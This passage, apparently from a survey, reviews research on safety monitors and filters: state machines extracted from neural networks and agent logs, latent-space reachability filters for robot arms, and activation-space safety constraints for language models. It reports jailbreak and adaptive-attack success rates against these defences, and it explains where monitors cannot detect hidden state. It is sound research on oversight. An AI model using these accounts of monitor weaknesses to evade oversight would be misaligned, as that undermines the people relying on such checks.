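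A machine that counts to eight and rejects everything deeper passes this check. The proof is correct for the machine, but the network accepts training strings of depth 11. Such a proof applies to the network only if the machine accepts everything that the network accepts. If the machine also accepts strings that the network rejects, the worst result is a false alarm. Moon and Varshney's refinement proof needs the same one-way match between model and dispatcher.

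Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, check the specification while the extraction is still going on:

```
1. Angluin's algorithm proposes a machine H.
2. Does H accept a sequence that the specification forbids?
     yes:  run the network on that sequence
             network accepts  -> real violation, stop
             network rejects  -> correct H, go to 1
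3. Does the network accept a random sequence that H rejects?
     yes:  correct H, go to 1
     no, after enough samples  -> report "satisfied"
```

Any violation this procedure reports is real, because the network has accepted the sequence. The verdict "satisfied" is only statistical, meaning that, with probability at least 1 − γ, a random sequence has a probability below ε of being a violation. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both γ and ε to 0.0005, which requires about 16,600 random sequences for the first comparison and somewhat more for each later one.

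That probability applies to sequences whose symbols the program picks at random. Nine opening brackets followed by nine closing ones is one of 262,144 bracket strings of that length. A network that wrongly accepted it would almost certainly pass the test, but an attacker does not choose strings at random.

To compare methods, Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 networks to imitate random machines and wrote 138 specifications for them. Each method had ten minutes per specification:

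| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing only | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract a machine, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check during extraction | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found the most violations, so the combined method missed at least 13. The combined method is faster, though, and its short counterexamples make the error easier to understand. The early machines average only 26 states, compared with 319 for full extraction, but they are often good enough to point to a violation.

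The extracted machine can also be used to find a family of errors from a single one. In one case the network wrongly accepted the sequence a, b, c, e, e. In the extracted machine, the first four symbols form a loop, so Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated them up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted all of these sequences. They found such a loop for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

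They also trained seven networks on real data about who met whom in places such as hospitals and schools. Each network had to recognise chains of contact along which an infection could spread. The networks classified 99% of test chains correctly on average, but the combined method found a violation in every network, usually in less than a second. Each counterexample was a chain of two people who had no contact in the data.

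*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) describes a way to verify a recurrent network without extracting a state machine. A program looks for invariants of the network, which reduce the problem to verifying a network without memory.

### A state machine learned from agent traces

A company that has only its agents' logs cannot query arbitrary sequences, as Angluin's algorithm does. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns a state machine from finished runs of language model agents, each marked only as a success or a failure.

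A parser extracts the tool, the arguments and the result from every step. A small neural network then assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 event types. These types come from training and have no meaning fixed in advance, unlike the predicates in Baheri and Wei's work, which an engineer chooses by hand. A recurrent network uses the sequence of events to estimate the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps.

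A separate program builds the state machine from the same events. It arranges all recorded event sequences in a tree and calculates, for each node, the share r of the n partial runs ending there that went on to fail within that number of steps. It merges two nodes if these shares are close and stay close after the same next events:

```
|r1 - r2| <= 1.36 · ( 1/sqrt(n1) + 1/sqrt(n2) )
```

This is a statistical version of Nerode's relation, with "similar risk" in place of "same verdict". The test allows larger differences when there is less data. With 100 partial runs at each node, the limit is 0.27, so the program can merge a history that fails 20% of the time with one that fails 40% of the time. With 400 at each node, the limit is 0.14, and the program keeps the two histories separate.

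Huang and colleagues tested the method on four agent benchmarks. The machines had between 5 and 32 states on average. They kept 90.9% of the recurrent network's prediction score, which measures how well the risk estimates rank partial runs that are about to fail above the others. The loss is larger when the machines are used to raise alarms. On SkillsBench, with thresholds set to allow false alarms on 10% of successful runs and predicting three steps ahead, the recurrent network warned of 74% of failures and the state machine 39%.

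The learned state machine can run alongside a second machine that tracks whether an agent has followed a rule. On τ²-Bench, where agents serve simulated customers, Huang and colleagues added the rule that an agent must read something between any two writes. This raised the state machine's prediction score from .457 to .510. In one state with an average failure risk of 13.8%, the risk was 9.8% for runs that had kept the rule and were ready to write, 15.8% for those that still had to read before writing again, and 30.8% for those that had broken the rule. The learned states had therefore discarded information that helps predict failure. Breaking the rule does not necessarily cause failures, since an agent already in trouble may write more often.

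In a separate check, they wrote five rules about specific tool calls and applied them to 359 runs from the benchmark's retail shop. They chose the rules after inspecting failed runs:

| Rule | Violated in successful runs (of 265) | Violated in failed runs (of 94) |
|---|---|---|
| The order's status permits the operation | 12 | 11 |
| Each replaced item has a replacement, and a modification changes the item | 3 | 4 |
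| The quantity does not exceed the stock | 0 | 1 |
| The replacement is an available variant of the same product | 1 | 1 |
| The refund goes to the original payment method or the owner's gift card | 6 | 3 |
| At least one rule | 21 | 19 |

The learned machine can join parts of different runs into a path that no agent ever took. Huang and colleagues therefore compared every suspected violation with the original record before counting it, just as Khmelnitsky and colleagues run the network on a suspected counterexample. The counts in the table are therefore based on the records, and a monitor for the five rules could have produced them without the learned machine. The learned machine adds an estimate of how likely a run is to fail from each point.

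One customer wanted to return one item and exchange a pair of boots, and preferred the exchange if the shop could not do both. In a failed run, the agent made the return first, which changed the order's status and ruled out the exchange, so the order was blocked in the control engineers' sense. In a successful run, the agent made the exchange first. Both runs broke the rule about order status. They also passed through the same state of the learned machine, which did not track that status, but the rule's own machine distinguished them.

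In this learned machine, an error means task failure, because the training labels record task failure. An agent that completes its task by a forbidden route counts as a success, as the 21 runs show. Huang and colleagues have not measured how the machine performs on new tasks or new agents.

### Belief states in small transformers

Nerode's relation also extends from verdicts to probabilities. For a system that predicts text, two histories lead to the same state if every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step, and tested whether the transformers' activations divide histories in this way.

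One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R for ever, where R is a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point has to work out the position in the pattern from the tokens. The result is a belief state, a probability for each position:

| Tokens so far | 0 is due | 1 is due | R is due | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
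| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After either "1, 0" or "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the beliefs differ. After "0, 1" the token after next is certain to be 0, while after "1, 0" it is 0 only a quarter of the time. An observer who kept only the next-token prediction would lose this difference and make worse predictions later.

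In a process with three hidden states and three tokens, each history of tokens gives a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so a belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible histories form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process and fitted a linear map from its 64 activations per token to the belief states. The mapped activations formed the fractal, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they fitted the map to belief states shuffled among the inputs, every point fell into the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

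A second process, in which every third bit is determined by the two random bits before it, has 36 distinct belief states. No single layer of the transformer contained their geometry, but all the layers together did. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states followed the distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95) much more closely than they followed the distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31).

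In a network like this, an engineer could specify an unsafe region as "the probability of hidden state 3 is above 10%", which is a linear inequality on the activations. But the labels for the hidden states come from the process that generated the data. Shai and colleagues calculated the true beliefs from known models with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and nobody has such a model of natural language. They expect the beliefs needed for natural language to have more dimensions than a transformer's activations, so that a network could store them only in compressed form. They also did not test whether the networks use the beliefs to make predictions. Another researcher built a transformer by hand that solves the second process without encoding the beliefs linearly, so failing to find the geometry does not prove that the information is absent.

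*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports the same structure in large language models. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds curved surfaces of belief in the activations of language models, but only in numerical settings, because continuous quantities to track are harder to find in ordinary language. A straight boundary between safe and unsafe beliefs may fit curved surfaces poorly.

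*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that earlier experiments used toy languages governed entirely by the hidden process, and that a transformer able to track beliefs in those languages may not necessarily do so in natural language. The paper therefore plants a hidden variable with known behaviour in natural-looking text, which provides true beliefs to compare with the activations.

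*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches large pretrained models without planting any structure in them. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features with only a few active at a time, to look for groups of features that form a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart. A group can have this shape without representing any belief if each feature covers a different part of one variable's range. The paper calls these tiling artifacts. One sign of them is that the best single feature predicts as well as the position within the whole shape.

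## Unsafe regions in a robot's learned world model

Shai and colleagues took the meaning of their networks' states from a known process. Nobody has such a process for a robot that handles household objects, but a person can often tell from a photograph that something has gone wrong. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) used such judgements to define an unsafe region for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles.

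A robot arm handling an open bag of sweets must not spill any. To write this rule as an equation, an engineer would need the position of every sweet, the shape of the soft bag and a model of how they all push on one another. Sweets lying on the table, however, are easy to recognise in an image. The unsafe region begins before the spill, because once the arm jerks the closed end of the bag upwards, the sweets will fall out even if the arm stops at once.

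Nakamura and colleagues built a latent safety filter on top of a world model. The world model compresses camera images into a latent state, a vector of unlabeled numbers, and predicts how that vector changes when the robot acts.

### The recursion

The method comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. It describes the error states by a margin ℓ, a number that is negative in every error state and positive elsewhere. The value V(s) is then the lowest margin the system will ever have if it starts in s and follows the best possible policy, as *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) defines it. The unsafe region therefore consists of all states with a negative value. The value satisfies

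```
V(s) = min( ℓ(s),  max over actions a of V(next state after a) )
```

Schmalz and Jain's formula for the unsafe region works the same way with the sign reversed, but it gives only 0 or 1, whereas V also measures how close the system comes to failure. Some versions of the recursion, such as the one in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026), also assume worst-case disturbances, as Schmalz and Jain's formula assumes worst-case outcomes. The recursion needs only a margin, a set of actions and a way to predict the next state, so researchers have also applied it to language models.

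Suppose that the world model has just four latent states:

| Latent state | Margin ℓ | Possible next states | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1: bag on the table | 0.9 | z1, z2 | 0.9 |
| z2: arm holds the closed end | 0.5 | z1, z3 | 0.5 |
| z3: arm has jerked the bag upwards | 0.2 | z4 | −0.6 |
| z4: sweets on the table | −0.6 | z4 | −0.6 |

To find the values, start with V = ℓ and apply the formula until nothing changes:

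```
V(z4) = min(-0.6, -0.6)            = -0.6
V(z3) = min( 0.2, -0.6)            = -0.6
V(z2) = min( 0.5, max(0.9, -0.6))  =  0.5
V(z1) = min( 0.9, max(0.9,  0.5))  =  0.9
```

The only error state is z4, but the unsafe region also contains z3. The gate therefore has to act in z2, where the arm can still put the bag down.

The formula alone does not determine the values. For z4 it reads V = min(−0.6, V), which −5 also satisfies. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a discounted version that has exactly one solution:

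```
V(s) = (1 - c) · ℓ(s) + c · min( ℓ(s), max over a of V(next state) )
```

The discount c is below 1. With c = 0.9, V(z3) is −0.52, still negative. But if the spill became unavoidable 14 steps before it happened, and the margin stayed at 0.2 until then, the first state from which it was unavoidable would have a value of about +0.02 and would count as safe. The discount therefore has to be close to 1 when a failure takes many steps to become visible.

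### Learning each part from images

In the real system, neural networks supply every part of the formula:

- **Encoder.** It turns the camera images, the arm's joint positions and the previous prediction into the latent state z.
- **Dynamics.** A second network predicts the next latent state from z and an action.
- **Classifier.** People label images as safe or as showing a failure, and a small network learns a margin ℓ(z) from the labels. Training adds a penalty of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) for each safe image and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) for each failure, where δ is a small positive number. This pushes ℓ above δ for safe images and below −δ for failures. The error states are all latent states with ℓ(z) < 0.
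- **Value and fallback policy.** Reinforcement learning approximates V and the action that maximises it. It practises on sequences that the dynamics network predicts, so the robot does not have to spill more sweets to learn.

A network has to compute the value because there are too many latent states to list. The latent state has 544 numbers in the first simulation and about 98,000 on the real robot.

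Before each action, the gate predicts the next latent state. If that state's value is above a threshold (0.3 on the real robot), the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. The gate needs no information about the person or program that proposed the action.

### A car, three blocks and a bag of sweets

The first test used a simulated car that drives at constant speed and must avoid a round obstacle. The true unsafe region can be computed on a grid in this case, so the filter could be checked against it. The filter learned from 2,000 random drives, using images and the car's heading. It classified 0.3% of all states as safe when they were unsafe, and 2.1% as unsafe when they were safe. For a filter with access to the car's true position, these error rates were 1.1% and 0.8%. Out of 250 starting states, the fallback policy kept the car safe from 240 with the image-based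 filter and from 246 with the true-position filter.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one unsafe run of 28 steps, the value became negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure only at the last step, when they were down. Over 50 starting positions, the arm knocked over a red block in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it, and completed the task safely in the rest. An older kind of filter, which estimates the risk of a violation, reduced violations to 22% only at a setting that left 70% of runs unfinished.

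For the Skittles test, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs on a real arm: 1,000 random movements, 150 successful grasps and 150 spills. They produced an unsafe policy by training it on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and three of those runs lost a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

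### What the learned error set refers to

The specification is now "ℓ(z) is never negative", which is a statement about a vector. It is also a statement about sweets only if the encoder keeps the facts that matter, the classifier has learned the right boundary from its labels, and the dynamics network correctly predicts what happens. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfect solution would assure only that the robot tries its hardest to avoid failure in its own representation of the world. They add that their actual system has no formal assurance, because each of its parts may contain errors.

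In some of Nakamura and colleagues' tests, the learned dynamics failed. The filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table, none of which were in its training data. It did not prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but that the dynamics network predicted the movement of a Skittles bag. In a variant of the car test, the training data contained no right turns, and the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. Missing data made the filter too cautious in the car test and too lenient with the M&Ms.

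Using the classifier means assuming that it is right about unlabelled images, as with the characterizer that Cheng and colleagues trained for road bends. The classifier also covers only failures visible in an image, which excludes the overheated pan in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025).

### An image as the specification

The classifier also fixes the error set during training, so a new rule requires new labels and a new value function. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user state the rule with a picture instead. In their hardware test an arm sweeps sweets across a table, and the user supplies a photograph of sweets lying where they must not go. The error states are those that resemble the photograph closely enough:

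```
ℓ(z; z_c) = - similarity( p(z), p(z_c) )
z is an error state if ℓ(z; z_c) <= δ
```

Here z_c is the latent state of the photograph, and p is a small projector network. During training, the system uses random images from its data as the forbidden image, so the value function learns to handle many rules at once.

A photograph of an unsafe state is ambiguous, because the unsafe feature could be the sweets' position, the arm's pose or the lighting. Agrawal and colleagues resolved this by training the projector on pairs of images with a similarity score computed from the positions of the sweets. In the car simulation, where position was again the relevant feature, the filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) was 94% with the projector and 76% without it. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle reached 97%.

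The threshold δ sets the size of the forbidden area. People label pairs of images as similar or not, and the system picks δ so that it recognises a chosen share of the similar pairs. When images were labelled similar if their cars were within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres of each other, the car's average closest approach was 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively.

On the real arm, Agrawal and colleagues also tried a photograph of a place between two regions, having trained a separate fixed filter for each. AnySafe identified the new unsafe region, but none of the three fixed filters did. The method handles only images that appeared in the world model's training data, and its projector needs a numerical score for each training pair, not just a label.

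### Predictions outside the training data

A world model can predict nonsense for situations it was not trained on. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that drives into a forbidden area missing from the training data. The model predicts that the car jumps to a safe place. The recursion uses this prediction and gives the state a high value.

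Their remedy adds unfamiliar transitions to the error states. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the networks disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network expects anyway. The new margin is

```
min( ℓ(z),  κ · (ε - u) )

u = disagreement about the last transition
ε = highest disagreement allowed
κ = a positive scaling constant
```

The recursion then avoids unfamiliar transitions in the same way it avoids spills. The threshold ε is chosen from held-out runs so that most transitions in most familiar runs stay below it. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that an unfamiliar transition will exceed ε.

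Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The lower failure rate came with five times as many interventions. Seo and colleagues also used the filter on a real arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 runs that had ended in a collapse, and fewer collapsed with the new filter than with the original. They stress that their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the whole system.

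### Predictions that are confidently wrong

Several networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone to the car simulation, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement stayed low even inside the zone, and the car hit the obstacle.

Cao and Bansal measure the error directly. At every step the robot has the latent state it predicted and the one that the encoder computes from the new image, and the distance between the two is the prediction error. From recent errors the filter sets a radius q, and then evaluates the next action by its worst nearby outcome:

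```
cautious value = lowest V(z) among all z within distance q of the prediction
```

If predictions have been accurate, q is small and the filter rarely intervenes. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose, q grew and the fallback policy steered the car away in time.

In 480 hardware runs of a robot arm using a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws through four filters under three conditions. When the filters received delayed images, the best of the three older filters rescued half as many failing throws as the new one. Delayed images make the predictions wrong but not unfamiliar, which probably explains why the disagreement measure missed the errors.

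The filter becomes more cautious only after an error occurs. Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the actual error exceeds the radius, but the bound is loose. With the settings of their simulated arm, it allows this in up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's interventions can make them differ. Cao and Bansal state that the method provides no formal safety guarantee.

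### When a certificate for the latent state holds for the robot

A formal guarantee needs a bound on the model's error that holds everywhere, rather than a record of recent errors. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out how large a safety margin such a bound requires. Their certificate is a barrier function h on the latent state, which plays the part of an invariant. The argument uses three conditions:

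In the model, h(predicted next z) ≥ (1 − α) · h(z), with 0 < α ≤ 1. The encoded real next state is always within γ of the prediction, and h changes by at most L per unit of distance.

Together:  h(actual next z) >= (1 - α) · h(z) - L·γ
```

If h(z) is at least −Lγ/α, the last line gives

```
h(actual next z) >= -(1 - α) · Lγ/α - Lγ = -Lγ/α
```

so the real system can never take h below −Lγ/α. With L = 1, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, this limit is −0.2. The robot is safe if no unsafe situation in the world has a latent state with h of −0.2 or more. The margin is proportional to the model's error, so halving γ halves it.

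Two of these conditions are hard to establish for a filter like the one for Skittles. The number γ is the largest error over every state in the region, so an average error on test data does not bound it. The first condition also requires h to recover after falling below zero, but the recursion for V guarantees only that the best action keeps V from falling. Without recovery, errors can add up from step to step.

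### Safe and unsafe situations with the same latent state

The last requirement, that no unsafe situation have a latent state that looks safe, can fail even if the model's predictions are perfect. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows this with a cart that balances a pole and must stay on a track reaching 2 metres to each side. Suppose the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it changes, discarding the cart's position. These two numbers are enough to balance the pole, and the model can predict them exactly because the cart's position does not affect the pole.

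In two simulated runs, the pole started at the same angle, but the cart started at rest in the middle of the track in one run and 1.5 metres off centre and moving in the other. The latent states and actions were identical throughout, yet the carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds. No monitor that uses only latent states and actions can distinguish such runs. This includes the disagreement measure and Cao and Bansal's prediction error, which is zero here.

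A certificate therefore needs a second margin D, the largest possible drop in true safety between situations with the same latent state. If safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends, and the hidden cart can be up to half a metre from the centre, D is 0.25. Mootz and colleagues prove that true safety never falls below −(Lγ/α + D) if h is no higher than true safety in one reference situation for each latent state. The bound is useful if the hidden quantity stays within limits, but no certificate exists if that quantity can grow without limit and safety keeps falling as it does.

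They also trained 60 encoders that compress the cart and pole's four numbers into two. Half were also trained to keep the cart's position recoverable from those two numbers. These encoders had somewhat larger measured model error on average, but their typical estimate of D was 0.03, compared with 0.80 for the others. After both margins were subtracted, the bound left a usable safe region for 29 of these 30 encoders and for none of the others. All but one of the 60 kept the cart on the track in the tests, so the two groups differed far more in the safety a bound could guarantee than in how they behaved.

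### Counting the overlap from logs

Estimating D requires the cart's true position, which a robot with only cameras does not have. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) instead compute an overlap from logged actions, each labelled safe or hazardous by its outcome. They group similar actions taken in similar latent states into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

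Suppose one cell holds 60 safe actions and another holds 40 safe actions and one hazard. The overlap, meaning the share of safe actions in cells that contain a hazard, is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the hazard only by also refusing the 40 safe actions. Any such filter that accepts no logged hazard must refuse at least the overlap share of safe actions. Practical filters make finer distinctions, but they still cannot separate situations with the same latent state.

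Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball to a goal, and a block stands in a random place. The ball's position and speed come from sensors, but only the camera images show the block. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazards:

| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards from the block accepted | Goals reached |
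|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on the labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of runs and the block in 11%. With the separate encoder, these collision rates fell to 6% and 1%.

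The first filter met its 2% target although it could not detect the block. The target is an average over all hazards, most of which do not involve the block, so the filter could accept 15% of those that did. To test block detection directly, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The first filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair. The filter with the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs.

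The world model's encoder receives images of the block but is trained only to help predict the next latent state, which it can do well without keeping information about the block. A separate encoder can recover information that the first one discarded, but only if the camera recorded it. The comparison covers one maze and one world model, and the 2% limit applies to the random actions in the log, not the actions the planner proposes.

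## Unsafe regions in a language model's activations

Nakamura and colleagues had to train a world model before they could mark unsafe states in it. A language model already computes thousands of activations for every token, and several groups have tried to define the unsafe region directly in terms of those activations. They run the model on text that people have labelled safe or unsafe and look for a boundary between the two sets of activations.

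The simplest boundary comes from a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations in one layer and compares it with a threshold. Training sets the weights to reproduce the labels as closely as possible. The boundary is a flat surface that divides the space of activations in two.

### The safety polytope

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, combine many such surfaces. Their safe set is a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces called facets, and a state is safe if it lies on the inner side of every facet:

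```
f = E(h)                    h: activations of one layer at the latest token
safe if  φ_k · f <= ξ_k     for every facet k = 1, ..., K
```

The concept encoder E is a small layer that multiplies the activations by a matrix and replaces negative results with zero. Training fits E, the directions φ and the thresholds ξ together. It penalises a safe example unless it is inside every facet by some margin, and an unsafe example unless it is outside one particular facet by the same margin. A text therefore counts as safe only if it meets every requirement.

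Suppose there are two features, "explosives" and "step-by-step instructions", and a single facet requires their sum to be at most 1.5. A news report about a bombing at (1.2, 0.1) and a cake recipe at (0.1, 1.3) are both safe, but bomb-making instructions at (1.2, 1.3) are unsafe. A safe region defined by facets is convex, meaning that any point on a straight line between two safe points also counts as safe. The encoder can relax this restriction somewhat by transforming the activations nonlinearly before the test.

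When a response's activations leave the safe region, the algorithm looks for the smallest change that brings them back inside, and the model computes its next token from the changed activations. In the example, the two features have to fall by 1.0 in total. Responses that stay inside are not changed. Chen and colleagues take only a few steps of an approximate search, so the corrected activations can still be slightly outside.

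A polytope was trained for each of three models on the three attacks that worked best against that model. Across nine attack methods that try to extract harmful answers, the share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. When Ministral instead refused every request outside the polytope, its MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, presumably because many harmless exam questions fell outside it.

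An ordinary neural classifier of the same size separated safe from unsafe text more accurately than the polytope (97% against 91% on Llama2), but steering with it gave weaker protection. Some facets reacted most to one kind of harm, such as kidnapping, sexual content or bullying, although training used no categories of harm. Many others rarely fired. The correction made the text incoherent under many attacks, especially for Ministral. Incoherent answers probably count as failed attacks, which would account for part of the improvement.

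### Fewer facets and curved boundaries

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) found that far fewer facets can be enough. The researchers replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder and trained a separate polytope for each of 14 categories of harm. On a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, two facets worked best for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies of 95% to 99%. They also tried cones, which enclose the unsafe states around an axis. They tested only on text from the same dataset as the training examples, and without an attacker.

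*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses curved boundaries. Each constraint is a small neural network whose output is positive for safe activations. A formula merges the constraints into one barrier B, and the correction enforces B with the kind of condition that Lutkus and colleagues used for robots. A setting α controls the strength of the correction.

Tran and colleagues compared the two methods on harmful requests that neither had met in training. In the adaptive attack, the attacker optimises prompts against the defended model:

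| Model | Nine standard attacks: no defence / polytope / BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence / polytope / BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% / 8.0% / 0.0% | 70% / 67% / 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% / 23.9% / 0.8% | 74% / 70% / 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% / 6.9% / 1.3% | 72% / 76% / 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% / 5.4% / 0.7% | 62% / 63% / 25% |

The polytope did much worse on Ministral here than in the original paper, possibly because Chen and colleagues held back some of the attack prompts for testing, while Tran and colleagues held back whole topics of harm. Against the adaptive attacker, the polytope gave almost no protection.

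Both methods also lowered Qwen2's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 25% to 13%. Raising α a hundredfold cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on Qwen2 to 3%, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts the model refused because they sound dangerous from 29% to 77%. Its MMLU score fell from 56% to 38%.

Tran and colleagues prove that the correction keeps B from crossing zero, given a local approximation of how the activations change. They state that this helps only if the learned barriers capture the intended property, and gives no worst-case guarantee about the text. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) proves a stronger result about the barrier, but its key assumption must be checked for each model over the whole region its activations may reach.

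### Predicting offensive text before it appears

A polytope check uses the present state, so it may trigger only after the harm has begun. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) instead look for states that will lead to harm, using the recursion that Nakamura and colleagues applied to the bag of sweets.

The state z is the activations of one layer at the latest token. Assuming that the model always chooses its most likely next token, each state has one successor, and its value V is the lowest margin from that state onward. The margin is ℓ = 0.5 − c, where c is the probability that the text so far is offensive, according to a classifier trained on 58 million tweets. If c is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 after four successive tokens, ℓ is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4. V is −0.4 at all four, so the state after the first token is already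 in the unsafe region. A small trained network estimates V from z before the model generates the later tokens.

On Llama2-7B this monitor caught 98% of the responses that became offensive and passed 75% of the others. Its alarms came 7 to 10 tokens early on average. On one test set, about 14% of the model's responses were offensive. At that rate, 1,000 responses would produce about 138 correct alarms and 215 false ones. In the same test the polytope flagged nearly everything, including 99.5% of inoffensive responses. Chen and colleagues designed the polytope for harm in general, but this test measured offensive language.

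When V falls below a threshold, the system tries small random changes to z and keeps the one with the highest value. This produced an inoffensive response for 54% to 85% of the prompts that would otherwise have led to offensive text, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 40% for the polytope. Some of the new text is strange. For example, a response that had described a rape became a question about how you would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Karnik and Bansal scored these responses with the same classifier that had defined the error states, so the scores cannot reveal harm that the classifier misses.

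Their state z also covers only the latest token, so two transcripts with nearly the same z can continue differently, like the two carts with identical poles in Mootz and colleagues' tests.

### Harm beneath a refusal

Karnik and Bansal's assumption excludes random token sampling, which models in use normally rely on. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) keep the randomness in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. They use the transcript as the state and ask how likely the model is to reach a harmful response.

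The full tree of responses is too large to compute, so the method follows only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a fixed share of the probability and a maximum number of branches. A language model or other judge labels the end of each branch, and the result is the total probability of the harmful branches. In one example, the most likely response is a refusal, but the harmful branches have a total probability of 28%.

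The sum is a lower bound, because the discarded branches may also be harmful. If the method keeps at least 95% of the probability at each of 20 steps, it may cover as little as 36% of the total.

Kapoor and colleagues tested four small models on 100 harmful requests. All four refused every request when they always chose the most likely token, yet the probability of harm ranged from 0.4% to 21.1%. Mistral-7B had the highest probability and two Qwen2.5 models had the lowest. The order reversed with the most effective of 18 known jailbreak prompts, which raised the probability to 78% for Mistral and 91% for both Qwen models.

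*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a harmful response as a bad prefix, meaning that it stays harmful whatever text follows, and relies on an outside judge to decide what is harmful. *GenCtrl* (2026) uses sampling to estimate which responses a dialogue can reach, with bounds on the error.

### Errors defined by outcomes

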